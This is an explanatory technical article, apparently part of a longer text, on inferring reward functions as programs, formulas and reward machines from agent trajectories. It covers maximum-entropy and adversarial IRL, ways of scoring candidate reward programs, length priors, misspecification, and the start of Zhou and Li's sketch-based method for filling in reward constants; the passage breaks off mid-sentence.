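# Inferring reward functions as programs and symbolic expressions from an agent's trajectories

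## Background: from observed behaviour to a reward written as code

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour that appears to pursue it. The input is a set of records of an agent's behaviour, such as a taxi driver's routes, a simulated robot's steps or a person's taps on a phone. The output is a rule that makes sense of this behaviour by assigning numbers to situations. For most of the field's history, the rule has been a list of weights on hand-chosen features or, in later work, a neural network. A smaller group of methods returns a *reward program*, which is code, an automaton or a formula that a person can read, run and edit.

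### Rewards, policies and trajectories

In reinforcement learning an agent finds itself in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The environment moves it to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ and pays it a number, the reward $r$. States, actions, transition probabilities and reward together make up a Markov decision process. The word "Markov" stands for a restriction that reward programs often escape: the next state and the reward depend on the present state and action alone, and nothing earlier counts. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. One run of the agent leaves a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions it went through, and the return of a trajectory is its total reward,

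$$R(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose an agent is in a small grid with a key in one corner and a locked door in the wall. If the designer gives the agent one point for opening the door, reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected return. Here, that policy is to walk to the key, pick it up, walk to the door and open it.

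In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the task of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to use it to teach machines skills by example and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. The observed agent's trajectories are called demonstrations, or expert trajectories.

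Copying the agent's moves directly is simpler than inferring its reward, and for many purposes it is enough. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give two situations in which the reward is worth inferring: when the environment will change, and when the aim is to learn what the agent intends. If someone moves the door to another wall, the copied moves no longer reach it, but an agent that has the reward can work out a new route. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, a system that searches for reward functions in Python, add that a reward is often far simpler to express than the policy that maximises it, which matters especially when the reward is written as a program. For example, "open the door" is a short description of a goal, but a policy for reaching it has to cover the moves from every starting position.

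### The maximum-entropy model

Real demonstrators make mistakes, so a method needs some model of how reward produces behaviour that leaves room for imperfection. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed one in which a trajectory's probability rises exponentially with its total reward:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')}.$$

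The sum $Z$ runs over every possible trajectory and makes the probabilities add up to one. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely. A trajectory with one more point of reward is about 2.7 times as likely, and one with five more points is about 148 times as likely. Where actions have random outcomes, the model also multiplies by the transition probabilities, so that chance outcomes are not mistaken for the agent's preferences. Many distributions over trajectories match the demonstrations on average, and the model is named after the one Ziebart and colleagues chose, which has the greatest entropy and so adds no preference beyond what the match requires.

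Inference then means choosing the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. For one demonstration in a deterministic environment the quantity to maximise is

$$\log P(\tau) = R(\tau) - \log Z,$$

and the two terms pull against each other. Raising the reward of the demonstrated trajectory helps, but raising the reward of everything else by as much cancels the gain through $Z$. A good candidate has to pay more for what the agent did than for what it could have done and did not.

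A refined version, maximum causal entropy, assumes the agent chooses each action knowing only what has happened so far. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

$Z$ is hard to compute because the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, which makes it impractical to add them up one at a time. Ziebart and colleagues avoided this with a recursion that works backwards from the end states and then forwards from the start. The recursion requires a list of the states and a model of how actions lead from one to another, which are available for a road map but not for a walking robot.

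### From likelihood to a discriminator

Adversarial IRL replaces the sum by a contest between two learners. Finn and others had sketched the idea in 2016 for whole trajectories. Fu and colleagues found that version too noisy to learn well and rebuilt it for single state-action pairs. At its centre is a discriminator, a classifier that tells demonstrations from other trajectories:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp(r(s,a))}{\exp(r(s,a)) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

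Here $\pi$ is the policy of a learning agent, whose runs serve as negative trajectories, and a value of $D$ near 1 means that the discriminator classifies a step as the expert's. Suppose the learner takes a certain action a quarter of the time. If the candidate reward for that action is 0, the discriminator outputs $1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8$. If the reward is $-3$, the output falls to about 0.17. An action that the learner takes often and that has a low reward probably came from the learner.

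Training alternates between two steps. First, the method fits the classifier $D$ to distinguish the learner's trajectories from the demonstrations, which changes the reward because $r$ is the only adjustable part of $D$. The learner then trains on $\log D - \log(1 - D)$, which equals $r(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$, and produces new trajectories. When the classifier can do no better than chance, $D$ is one half everywhere and $r$ equals $\log \pi(a \mid s)$.

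At that end point, the recovered "reward" only restates the expert's policy, so it is valid where it was learned but unreliable elsewhere. Fu and colleagues therefore split the learned function into a reward $g(s)$ that depends only on the state and a correction $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$. They proved that $g$ recovers the ground-truth reward up to a constant in deterministic environments where that reward depends only on the state.

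The formula uses only the number that $r$ returns for a step, so $r$ can be a Python function as well as a network. Sapora and colleagues score their candidate reward programs with this same discriminator.

### Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

No amount of data about one agent in one environment can determine a unique reward. A reward that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrated one, because they all earn zero. Multiplying a reward by any positive constant also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a door, for example, its best route is the same whether the door is worth one point or ten.

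Potential-based shaping is subtler. Pick any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and add to the reward the discounted change in that number:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the optimal policy stays the same whatever $\Phi$ is. In the discounted sum of the extra terms along a trajectory of $T$ steps, each $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ cancels against the $-\Phi(s)$ of the following step, leaving $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. This sum doesn't depend on the states in between, the agent cannot change where it started, and the influence of the last state fades with discounting as $T$ grows.

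In the key-and-door grid, let $\Phi$ be 1 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, and ignore discounting. The shaped reward adds 1 when the agent picks up the key and subtracts 1 when it drops it, so repeating the two actions gains nothing. If a designer rewarded the pickup but set a smaller penalty for the drop, the agent would pick up and drop the key over and over and never head for the goal, as Zhou and Li (2021) warn in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*. Ng and colleagues showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, any addition that is not potential-based may make a worse policy optimal. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, later extended the result to the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

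The maximum-entropy model removes some of this freedom. Under the zero reward all trajectories are equally likely, so it fits the demonstrations worse than any reward that makes them more likely than other trajectories. Doubling a reward squares the odds between a better and a worse trajectory, so the reward's scale measures how reliably the agent takes the better one. Shaping still leaves these odds unchanged if there is no discounting and all trajectories share a start and an end state, because it then adds the same constant to every return, and the constant cancels against $Z$. A recovered program can therefore reproduce the behaviour perfectly and still differ from the reward that the agent was built to maximise.

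### Three ways to represent a reward

The oldest representation is a weighted sum, $r(s) = \theta_1 f_1(s) + \theta_2 f_2(s) + \dots$, in which a person supplies the features $f$ and the method finds the weights $\theta$. Abbeel and Ng assumed a reward of this form in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Ziebart and colleagues applied it to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose cars logged more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. Their 22 features covered road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. The learned weights gave a penalty in seconds for each feature, such as a mile of local road or a hard left turn. On trips held out from training, the most likely route under these weights shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a model that picked the fastest route.

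A reward written as a weighted sum of features is easy to read, but someone has to choose the right features before inference starts. The sum cannot express "the door counts only if the key came first" unless one of the features already encodes that whole condition, in which case little is left to infer.

Fu and colleagues replace the sum with a neural network, which forms its own features from the raw state. The resulting reward function is a large set of numbers that no one can interpret. Zhou and Li object that this makes it hard to impose specific requirements on the reward, such as that nothing be rewarded more than reaching the goal.

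A reward program has named parts, like the features of a weighted sum, but the way they combine is not fixed in advance. Zhou and Li define their hypothesis language with two rules. A term is a constant, a hole (a blank for a value still to be found) or the input trajectory; an expression is a term, or a function applied to smaller expressions. The designer chooses the available functions, and every reward that the rules can build from them is a candidate. In principle, a search can then vary the structure as well as the numbers, and build a condition that nobody thought to include as a feature. Zhou and Li, however, leave the structure to a person and infer only the numbers.

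A reward program can also use the agent's history, by storing a flag, keeping a count or scanning the trajectory so far. A Markovian reward has to give an agent standing at a door the same reward whether it fetched a key on the way or found the door ajar, unless the state records the difference. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, describe the same problem in robotics, where similar-looking scenes can belong to different stages of a task and progress depends on which subgoals the robot has completed or undone.

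Writing a reward as a program or symbolic expression usually means giving up gradients. A small change to one weight of a neural network shifts its output slightly, and the training procedure uses that shift to decide which way to adjust the weight. Replacing "key" with "ball" in a program either makes the output jump or leaves it unchanged. The constants in a smooth formula can still have gradients, but the choice of operators does not. Zhou and Li place some of their unknown numbers inside the conditions of if-statements, where a small change has no effect until it flips a branch. They therefore draw candidate values at random from a distribution and shift the distribution towards values that do well. Sapora and colleagues keep a population of programs and use a language model to rewrite them.

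Whatever search method is used, code also needs named quantities to refer to. Zhang and colleagues note that a simulator provides the explicit state variables that executable rewards depend on, but an open-ended physical scene mostly does not. Sapora and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own system, giving the example of "navigate to the cat", a goal for which a camera image provides very little that a program can refer to.

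### One goal in four notations

In this example, the goal "open the door after picking up the key" is worth one point, and the run ends once the agent meets it. All four notations below assume a detector that reports when the agent picks up the key and when it opens the door.

**A formula over counters.** Let $K_t$ and $D_t$ be the number of key pickups and of door openings up to and including step $t$. Then

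$$r_t = (D_t - D_{t-1}) \cdot \min(1, K_{t-1}).$$

The first factor is 1 only at steps where the agent opens the door. The second is 0 until the agent has picked up a key.

**A sketch with holes.** In a notation close to Zhou and Li's, a person fixes the structure and leaves the amounts blank:

```
reward(traj) =
  match event(last step of traj) with
  | pick_up_key -> ?1
  | open_door   -> if count(pick_up_key, traj) > 0 then ?2 else ?3
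  | otherwise   -> 0

constraints:  ?1 <= ?2   and   ?3 <= 0
```

Filling the holes with 0, 1 and 0 gives the same reward as the formula. Other fillings also satisfy the constraints, such as one that gives a small reward for the key on its own, so the choice between them has to be based on the demonstrations.

**A reward machine.** Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a finite automaton with a set of states $U$, an initial state $u_0$, a set of terminal states, a rule for moving between states when events occur, and a rule for the reward on each move. Their introductory example has two stages, getting coffee and delivering it to an office. With a key and a door it becomes:

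| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (no key yet) | picks up key | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | anything else | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ (has had the key) | opens door | end | 1 |
| $u_1$ | anything else | $u_1$ | 0 |

**A Python function.**

```python
def reward(events):
    # events: what happened at each step so far, oldest first
    if events[-1] == "open_door" and "pick_up_key" in events[:-1]:
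        return 1.0
    return 0.0
```

The four give the same result on every run but keep their memory in different places. The formula has no memory and relies on counters that someone has prepared. The sketch and the Python function read the earlier steps of the trajectory. Python code can also store values between calls. For example, one program that Sapora and colleagues' search produced, for setting a timer on an Android phone, is a small class that stores the requested time and a success flag. The reward machine's memory is its current state. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that if the agent observes both the environment state and the machine state, the reward becomes Markovian again, so ordinary learning algorithms apply.

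The notations also differ in which rewards they can express. A reward machine with a single state can express any Markovian reward. More states let it distinguish histories that regular expressions can describe, which covers sequences, loops and conditions, but it cannot count without limit. "One point per door, but never more doors than keys" would need a new machine state for every additional key, while the formula only needs to compare $D_t$ with $K_t$. The standard machine also outputs fixed amounts, so it cannot represent a noisy reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) removes this limitation by letting the machine's outputs vary at random. An automaton is easy to write as a sketch, which Zhou and Li do by adding one variable for its current state.

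For inference, the practical difference between these representations is what a search can change. In a sketch, it can change only a few numbers. In a formula, it can rearrange operators and constants but must use the counters it is given. In a reward machine, it chooses the number of states and the transitions between them. In free-form Python, it can change the whole program, including how the code reads the raw state, so the number of candidates is enormous.

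### Two neighbours that are easy to confuse with it

Some researchers write or learn *policies* as programs that map an agent's observations to actions, such as turning left when the way ahead is blocked. A reward program doesn't specify actions, so the agent still has to learn a policy from it. Zhou and Li chose rewards over policies because many training methods can use the same good reward function.

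The other related approach is to have a language model write reward code from a description of the task. In Eureka, the best-known system, the model drafts reward code and refines it using summaries of training runs (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*). Eureka infers nothing from demonstrations, and Sapora and colleagues point out that it needs the ground-truth reward, which IRL methods lack, to judge its drafts.

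### The usual test environments

Three families of environments recur in experiments on reward programs.

- MiniGrid is a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors, boxes and balls, in which the agent sees at most a 7-by-7 patch in front of it and by default earns a reward only for finishing the task.
- BabyAI uses the same kind of grid and adds an instruction in words, such as going to the red ball or opening two doors in order.
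- MuJoCo is a physics simulator whose standard tasks (Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid) involve controlling a jointed body through continuous numbers, with no ready-made events for a program to name.

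## How a candidate reward program is scored against trajectories

A search over reward programs needs a number, the fitness, to decide which of two candidates to keep. Outside experiments nobody knows the ground-truth reward, so the number has to come from trajectories. Researchers use four such scores:

- likelihood, the probability of the demonstrations if the agent were pursuing the candidate reward
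- the loss of a discriminator built from the candidate
- ranking accuracy, or how often the candidate pays a demonstration more than some other trajectory
- the performance of a policy trained on the candidate

### Likelihood

In the earlier grid with the key and the door, suppose the door is unlocked, actions are deterministic, and only four trajectories are possible: the agent picks up the key and then opens the door, opens the door without the key, picks up the key and stops, or does neither. Program P1 gives a reward of 2 if the agent opens the door. Program P2 gives a reward of 2 for opening the door only if the agent picked up the key first. In every demonstration, the agent picks up the key and then opens the door.

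The maximum-entropy model gives each run the probability $e^{R(\tau)}/Z$. P1 pays for two of the four trajectories and P2 for one, so

$$Z_1 = 2e^2 + 2 \approx 16.78, \qquad Z_2 = e^2 + 3 \approx 10.39.$$

Since $e^2$ is about 7.39, the demonstrated run has probability $7.39/16.78 = 0.440$ under P1 and $7.39/10.39 = 0.711$ under P2.

| Trajectory | P1 pays | P2 pays | Probability under P1 | Probability under P2 |
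|---|---|---|---|---|
| key then door | 2 | 2 | 0.440 | 0.711 |
| door only | 2 | 0 | 0.440 | 0.096 |
| key only | 0 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.096 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.096 |

P2 fits better because it pays nothing for the door-only run. Each demonstration multiplies the odds of P2 against P1 by about 1.61.

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, worked out the same effect for yes-or-no rewards, which a trajectory either satisfies or fails. Let $\bar\varphi$ be the share of demonstrations that satisfy a candidate $\varphi$, and $\tilde\varphi$ the share of runs that would satisfy it if the agent acted at random. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood of $n$ demonstrations is then approximately

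$$n\left[\bar\varphi \log\frac{\bar\varphi}{\tilde\varphi} + (1-\bar\varphi)\log\frac{1-\bar\varphi}{1-\tilde\varphi}\right].$$

A candidate scores well if the demonstrator satisfies it far more often than chance would. If random actions produce the four trajectories equally often, they satisfy P1 half the time and P2 a quarter of the time, so each successful demonstration doubles the odds of P2 over P1. The factor of 1.61 also approaches 2 as the reward in both programs rises above 2. Among nested candidates that accept the same demonstrations, the narrowest always scores highest, and the narrowest possible program rewards only the recorded trajectories.

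### A prior that falls with program length

The usual protection against such programs is a prior probability that shrinks as the program grows. If $L(r)$ is the length of program $r$ in bits, Bayes' rule gives the posterior

$$P(r \mid \tau_1,\dots,\tau_n) \;\propto\; 2^{-L(r)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\tau_i \mid r).$$

Maximising the posterior probability of a reward program $r$ under the prior $2^{-L(r)}$ is the same as minimising $L(r) - \sum_i \log_2 P(\tau_i \mid r)$, the number of bits needed to write down the program and then use it to encode the demonstrations $\tau_i$. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* explicitly equates choosing the shortest total description with Bayesian inference under this prior.

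Suppose that the extra condition makes P2 three symbols longer than P1, at 1 bit a symbol, so the prior odds of P2 against P1 are 1 to 8. Describing one demonstration takes 1.18 bits under P1 and 0.49 under P2, so each demonstration offsets 0.69 of P2's 3 extra bits. After $n$ demonstrations the odds of P2 against P1 are $1.61^n/8$. They are 0.85 after four demonstrations and 1.37 after five, when P2 becomes the more probable program. After ten they are 15 to 1.

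The turning point comes at the fifth demonstration only because each symbol counts as 1 bit; at 2 bits, it would come at the ninth. Designers set this weight of program size relative to fit by hand. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) minimises the size of an automaton plus $\theta$ times the "surprise" of the demonstrations, which is their negative log-probability. *L\*LM* (2024) uses the same two terms but puts the adjustable weight on size.

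Length also depends on the notation. The 2021 system encodes an automaton mainly by listing the transitions that change state. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (2022) instead writes a task as several small automata joined together, which changes which tasks count as short. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers reward machines using a prior over transitions rather than a count of symbols. Each transition has a 3/5 chance of staying in the same state and a 3/4 chance of giving zero reward. In a three-state machine, each transition that moves to another state therefore divides the prior by three relative to one that stays, equivalent to adding about 1.6 bits.

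A prior on length works only with a likelihood that favours narrow programs. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath et al., 2021) compared two likelihoods for formulas made of several required clauses. One gave every satisfied formula the same probability, $1-\epsilon$. The other doubled a formula's likelihood for each clause that a demonstration satisfied. When the task was to visit four points in a fixed order, the equal-probability likelihood favoured simple formulas that were true of every demonstration but captured little of the task. The clause-counting likelihood recovered the full order better. With the equal-probability likelihood, P1 would outscore P2 however many "key then door" demonstrations were added, because both programs accept them and P1 is shorter.

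Some priors favor plausible programs rather than short ones. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) infer Python programs that state a demonstrator's goals and constraints for a robot planner. They consider the search degenerate without a prior because so many programs fit one or two demonstrations. Their prior comes from a vision-language model, which proposes programs that describe plausible human aims.

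### The locked door and the set of alternatives

Now suppose the door is locked, so that the agent needs the key to open it and "door only" cannot happen. P1 and P2 assign the same reward to each of the three remaining trajectories. Both programs therefore have $Z = e^2 + 2 \approx 9.39$ and give the demonstrated run a probability of 0.787, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. P1 keeps its 8-to-1 advantage after any number of demonstrations, even if the agent was built to maximise P2.

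Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of demonstrations. If two tasks lead to nearly the same behaviour in a given environment, only a strong prior or outside information can tell them apart. Their example is a task that includes avoiding tiles of a certain colour, demonstrated in a grid that has none. In the key-and-door case, five demonstrations in a changed environment, with the door unlocked, would be enough.

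This result depends on leaving the door-only run out of $Z$, because the locked door makes that run impossible. If $Z$ still includes it, each demonstration again favors P2 by 1.61 to 1, although the agent never had that option. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this kind of mistake in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their opening example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper pack. An observer who assumes the shopper compared both packs concludes that the shopper likes to pay more.

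In a gridworld with lava, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who considered only routes that ended at the goal, all of which crossed lava. The inference procedure assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a lava-free route, so its estimate of the reward was badly wrong. In the worst cases they found, inference moved towards the opposite of the true reward. They also proved that some errors cancel on average, making the expected loss zero. This happens when the person would choose the same run from the actual and assumed sets of options, and each set is equally likely to be mistaken for the other.

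Computing $Z$ requires a list of the possible trajectories, a model to plan with, or samples. For every candidate machine, Topper and colleagues compute the long-term value of each action in the environment combined with the machine's states. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) uses the causal version of the maximum-entropy model for environments with random outcomes, and also needs the transition probabilities. Zhou and Li estimate $Z$ by importance sampling. They draw trajectories from a learning agent and weight each one by $e^{R(\tau)}$ divided by the probability that the agent would produce it. If no sampled trajectory opens the door without the key, the estimates of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are identical, as they would be if the door were locked.

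### Discriminator loss, ranking accuracy and the choice of negatives

The discriminator score needs negative trajectories instead of $Z$. With the discriminator $D$ from the Background section, the score to maximise is

$$f(r) = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{demonstrations}} \log D \;+\; \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{negatives}} \log(1-D).$$

Sapora and colleagues compute it over single states, but for simplicity this example treats a whole run as one item. The negatives come from a random policy that produces each of the four trajectories a quarter of the time. A run that earns 2 then gets $D = e^2/(e^2+0.25) = 0.967$, and a run that earns 0 gets $D = 0.8$. Over many negatives, P1 scores −2.55 and P2 scores −2.10. The whole difference comes from the door-only negatives, which P1 gives the same reward as demonstrations. Without them, the two programs would tie.

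A set of eight random negatives has about a one in ten chance of containing no run that opens the door without the key. This chance can be much higher in a larger environment. If random play produces such a run once in a thousand runs, a set of 500 negatives has a 61% chance of containing none.

Unlike likelihood, the discriminator score depends on the absolute level of the reward. If P2's reward were 2 lower for every run, each trajectory would keep the same probability because the change cancels against $Z$, but the discriminator score would rise from −2.10 to −0.95. A candidate can therefore gain fitness from a constant that doesn't change which of these four runs is best.

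Ranking accuracy ignores levels altogether. It is the share of pairs, each made of one demonstration $\tau^+$ and one negative $\tau^-$, in which the candidate puts the demonstration higher:

$$A(r) = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } R(\tau^+) > R(\tau^-)}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

With one negative of each undemonstrated kind, P2 scores 1, while P1 scores 2/3 because it gives the demonstration and the door-only run the same reward. Without the door-only negative, both score 1. Sapora and colleagues say their reported fitness of 1.0 means that every expert state receives a higher value than every negative state. This fitness must be a ranking measure, because the discriminator score is a sum of log probabilities and cannot exceed 0. A perfect ranking doesn't determine the size of the rewards, so P2 would score 1 whether it gave a reward of 2 or 0.002.

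For both scores, then, a negative trajectory is informative only if the competing programs disagree about it. Most negatives that are easy to collect do little to distinguish between programs. For Android phone tasks such as setting a timer, Sapora and colleagues took negatives from other apps, including the calculator and the calendar. A program that only recognised the clock app could separate many of these from the demonstrations without checking the timer. In BabyAI, their negatives came from an untrained agent. Given enough demonstrations, they reached an accuracy of 0.95 with a single negative trajectory. But the held-out negatives came from the same untrained agent, so if that agent almost never violates a condition, the test would contain almost no violations of it either.

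A learner trained on the current candidate produces harder negatives. If it follows the maximum-entropy model, a learner trained on P1 opens the door without the key in 44% of its runs, and these are the runs that reveal P1's flaw. Sapora and colleagues added such trajectories ten times in their MuJoCo experiments. When the candidate is correct, as P2 is, the learner mostly produces "key then door", and labelling those runs as negatives penalises P2 for rewarding them. A search that keeps adding such negatives must therefore account for a correct program's score falling.

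Labels from a person avoid this problem. In *Language Inference for Reward Learning*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) infer regular expressions, which are patterns over strings of events, from runs labelled as successes or failures. They keep only patterns that accept every success and reject every failure, and prefer the simplest of these. In most of their tasks, extra labelled runs chosen at random helped only a little. Letting the system choose which runs to have labelled improved accuracy markedly in a crafting game, but was no better than random sampling in an object-collecting game. For testing, they listed and ranked every possible trajectory in new environments, which ensures that no informative negative is missing but is feasible only in small worlds.

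Shah and colleagues also use labelled failures, which they score with a separate likelihood. Two formulas that both reject a failed run get nearly the same likelihood; the ratio between a five-clause and a six-clause formula is about 1.02. A formula that accepts the failed run gets a much lower likelihood.

### Performance of a trained policy

The most direct test is to train an agent on the candidate and observe its behavior, which requires a reinforcement-learning run for each candidate. The test also requires a standard for judging that behavior, which in experiments is normally the ground-truth reward or a success check built into the benchmark. Where neither exists, the trained agent's runs can only be compared with the demonstrations, which again requires a discriminator or a ranking.

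Topper and colleagues ran this test on three small gridworlds. They trained an agent with the inferred machine and scored 100 of its runs with the true reward. The agent averaged 0.68 against the demonstrator's 0.55 in a coffee-delivery task, and 2.0 against 1.37 in a version with weak and strong coffee. They had deliberately made the demonstrator noisy, so an agent that fully optimises a correctly inferred reward can outperform the demonstrations.

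A low success rate is harder to interpret, because the training may have failed rather than the reward. In one BabyAI task that Sapora and colleagues devised, placing an object between two others, agents succeeded 9% of the time whether they were trained on the ground-truth reward or the inferred program. In another, opening a matching door, agents succeeded 79% of the time with the ground-truth reward but 35% with the inferred program, although Sapora and colleagues report perfect ranking accuracy on all their BabyAI tasks. A program can rank every finished run above every unfinished one and still give a learner too little guidance before it finishes the task. When this happens, Sapora and colleagues show the language model full demonstrations with the current reward at each state and have it rewrite the program so that the reward rises steadily.

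A high result doesn't identify the program either. Agents trained on P1 and P2 behave alike when the door is locked. When the door is unlocked and P1 is the ground truth, an agent trained on P2 still earns the full 2 points, after fetching a key it didn't need. If P2 is the ground truth instead, an agent trained on P1 may go straight to the unlocked door and earn nothing. A program that is too strict is therefore more likely to score well on this test than one that is too lenient.

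### The assumption that the agent is near-optimal

Every score that uses demonstrations assumes they are good examples of pursuing the reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three common versions of this assumption. The agent may be exactly optimal, follow the maximum causal entropy model, or be Boltzmann-rational, meaning it chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$. $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes $a$ and acts optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ measures how reliably it picks the better action. Zhou and Li assume an optimal expert. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues assume only that the demonstrator satisfies the true specification at least as often as random actions would.

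Random slips affect the scores differently. Suppose the agent is pursuing P2 but sometimes opens the door without the key. Under the likelihood score, one such door-only run multiplies the odds in favour of P1 by 4.6, which cancels about three clean demonstrations. If more than 24% of the runs are door-only and the rest are clean, additional data favours P1. Ranking accuracy, with the three negatives used above, switches to P1 when the share of door-only runs passes a third. The discriminator score switches at about 36% if both programs' rewards are lowered by 2 throughout. A rule that accepts only programs consistent with every demonstration, like the one for regular expressions, eliminates P2 at the first slip.

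The likelihood figures depend on $\beta$, which was 1 in the worked example if it multiplies the total reward of a run. At $\beta = 0.1$ the modeled agent acts almost at random, so each clean run is weak evidence and P2 overcomes the length prior only at the 41st demonstration. At $\beta = 5$ P2 overcomes it at the fourth clean run, but a single slip outweighs 13 clean runs.

When Topper and colleagues inferred reward machines, setting $\beta$ too low could make machines that fitted the data worse look more plausible than the true one. Setting it too high made likelihood ratios so extreme that the prior no longer mattered. They kept $\beta$ high, at 50, but made the likelihood ratio less extreme during the search and left the prior unchanged. Shah and colleagues set the tolerance for violations directly, so that one demonstration that breaks a formula cancels four that satisfy it.

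Systematic errors are worse, because more data does not average them out. If an agent wants only the door but always fetches the key out of habit, every score that compares the programs with its demonstrations will favour P2 over P1 or at best leave them tied. Something similar happened when Shah and colleagues recorded 71 demonstrations by six people of setting a dinner table. Under a prior that favoured long chains of steps, the most probable formula included a rule that the fork goes down before the spoon. The task had no such rule, but only four of the demonstrations broke it.

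How far an agent's behaviour can depart from the assumed model without harm depends on the model, and Skalse and Abate derived exact conditions for each of the three standard models. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they later found that a very mild error in the assumed behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward, so a roughly correct model may not be enough.

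## Inferring the missing numbers in a hand-written reward program

A method has to produce candidate reward programs as well as rank them with a score. Producing them is easiest when only some numbers are missing, as in the sketches that Zhou and Li used in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (2021). *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine* (Zhou and Li, 2022) extended the approach to automata. Both papers start from the observation that an engineer can usually list the events that matter in a task but finds it hard to say how many points each one should be worth.

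### The Door-Key sketch and its constraints

In DoorKey, a MiniGrid task, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal tile. Zhou and Li's sketch for the task has five holes. In simplified notation:

```
reward(traj) =
  match event(last step of traj) with
  | reach_goal  -> ?1
  | unlock_door -> ?2
  | close_door  -> if ?3 * count(close_door, traj) + ?2 < 0 then 0 else ?3
  | pick_up_key -> if count(unlock_door, traj) > 0 then 0 else ?4
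  | drop_key    -> if count(unlock_door, traj) > 0 then 0 else ?5
  | otherwise   -> 0
```

The designer also supplies the `event` function, which labels each step with what the agent just did. Once the door is unlocked, the last two conditions switch off the rewards for handling the key.

Plausible-looking numbers can make the pick-up-and-drop loop from the Background section more rewarding than finishing the task. Suppose the goal is worth 1, unlocking the door 0.5, picking up the key 0.5 and dropping it −0.2. Finishing the task then earns 2 points, but seven rounds of the loop earn 2.1. Closing the door is a wasted move and deserves a penalty, but if the penalties accumulate, a half-trained agent may learn to avoid the door altogether. The condition on `close_door` waives the penalty once the total penalty would exceed the reward for unlocking.

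To rule out bad values, the designer adds *symbolic constraints*, which are logical conditions on the holes. Zhou and Li's notation allows "and", "or" and "not", but their experiments use only lists of linear inequalities that must all hold. DoorKey has five:

| Intention | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The goal pays the most | $?_1 \ge$ every other hole |
| Unlocking the door pays the second most | $?_2 \ge\ ?_3,\ ?_4,\ ?_5$ |
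| Picking up and dropping an unused key gains nothing | $?_4 + ?_5 \le 0$ |
| Closing the door earns nothing | $?_3 \le 0$ |
| The penalty for closing the door is mild | $?_2 + ?_3 \ge 0$ |

Both papers print the last inequality with the opposite sign. With that sign, the penalty would be at least as large as the reward for unlocking, and unless the two were equal, the sketch would waive the penalty from the first closing. Zhou and Li explain that the penalty should be limited, which requires the sign shown here.

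Constraints alone cannot pick out a useful reward, because setting every hole to zero satisfies all five. The demonstrations have to do the rest.

### Fitting the holes without differentiating the program

Zhou and Li want hole values under which the maximum-entropy model would produce trajectories like the expert's. A sketch may have no filling that achieves this exactly, so they settle for one that makes the two sets of trajectories hard to tell apart. The 2021 algorithm trains three neural networks together:

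- a sampler, which outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over the hole values
- a neural reward $f$, which serves to tell demonstrations from other trajectories
- an agent policy $\pi_A$.

If $l_t$ is the reward that a completed program gives at step $t$, the discriminator is

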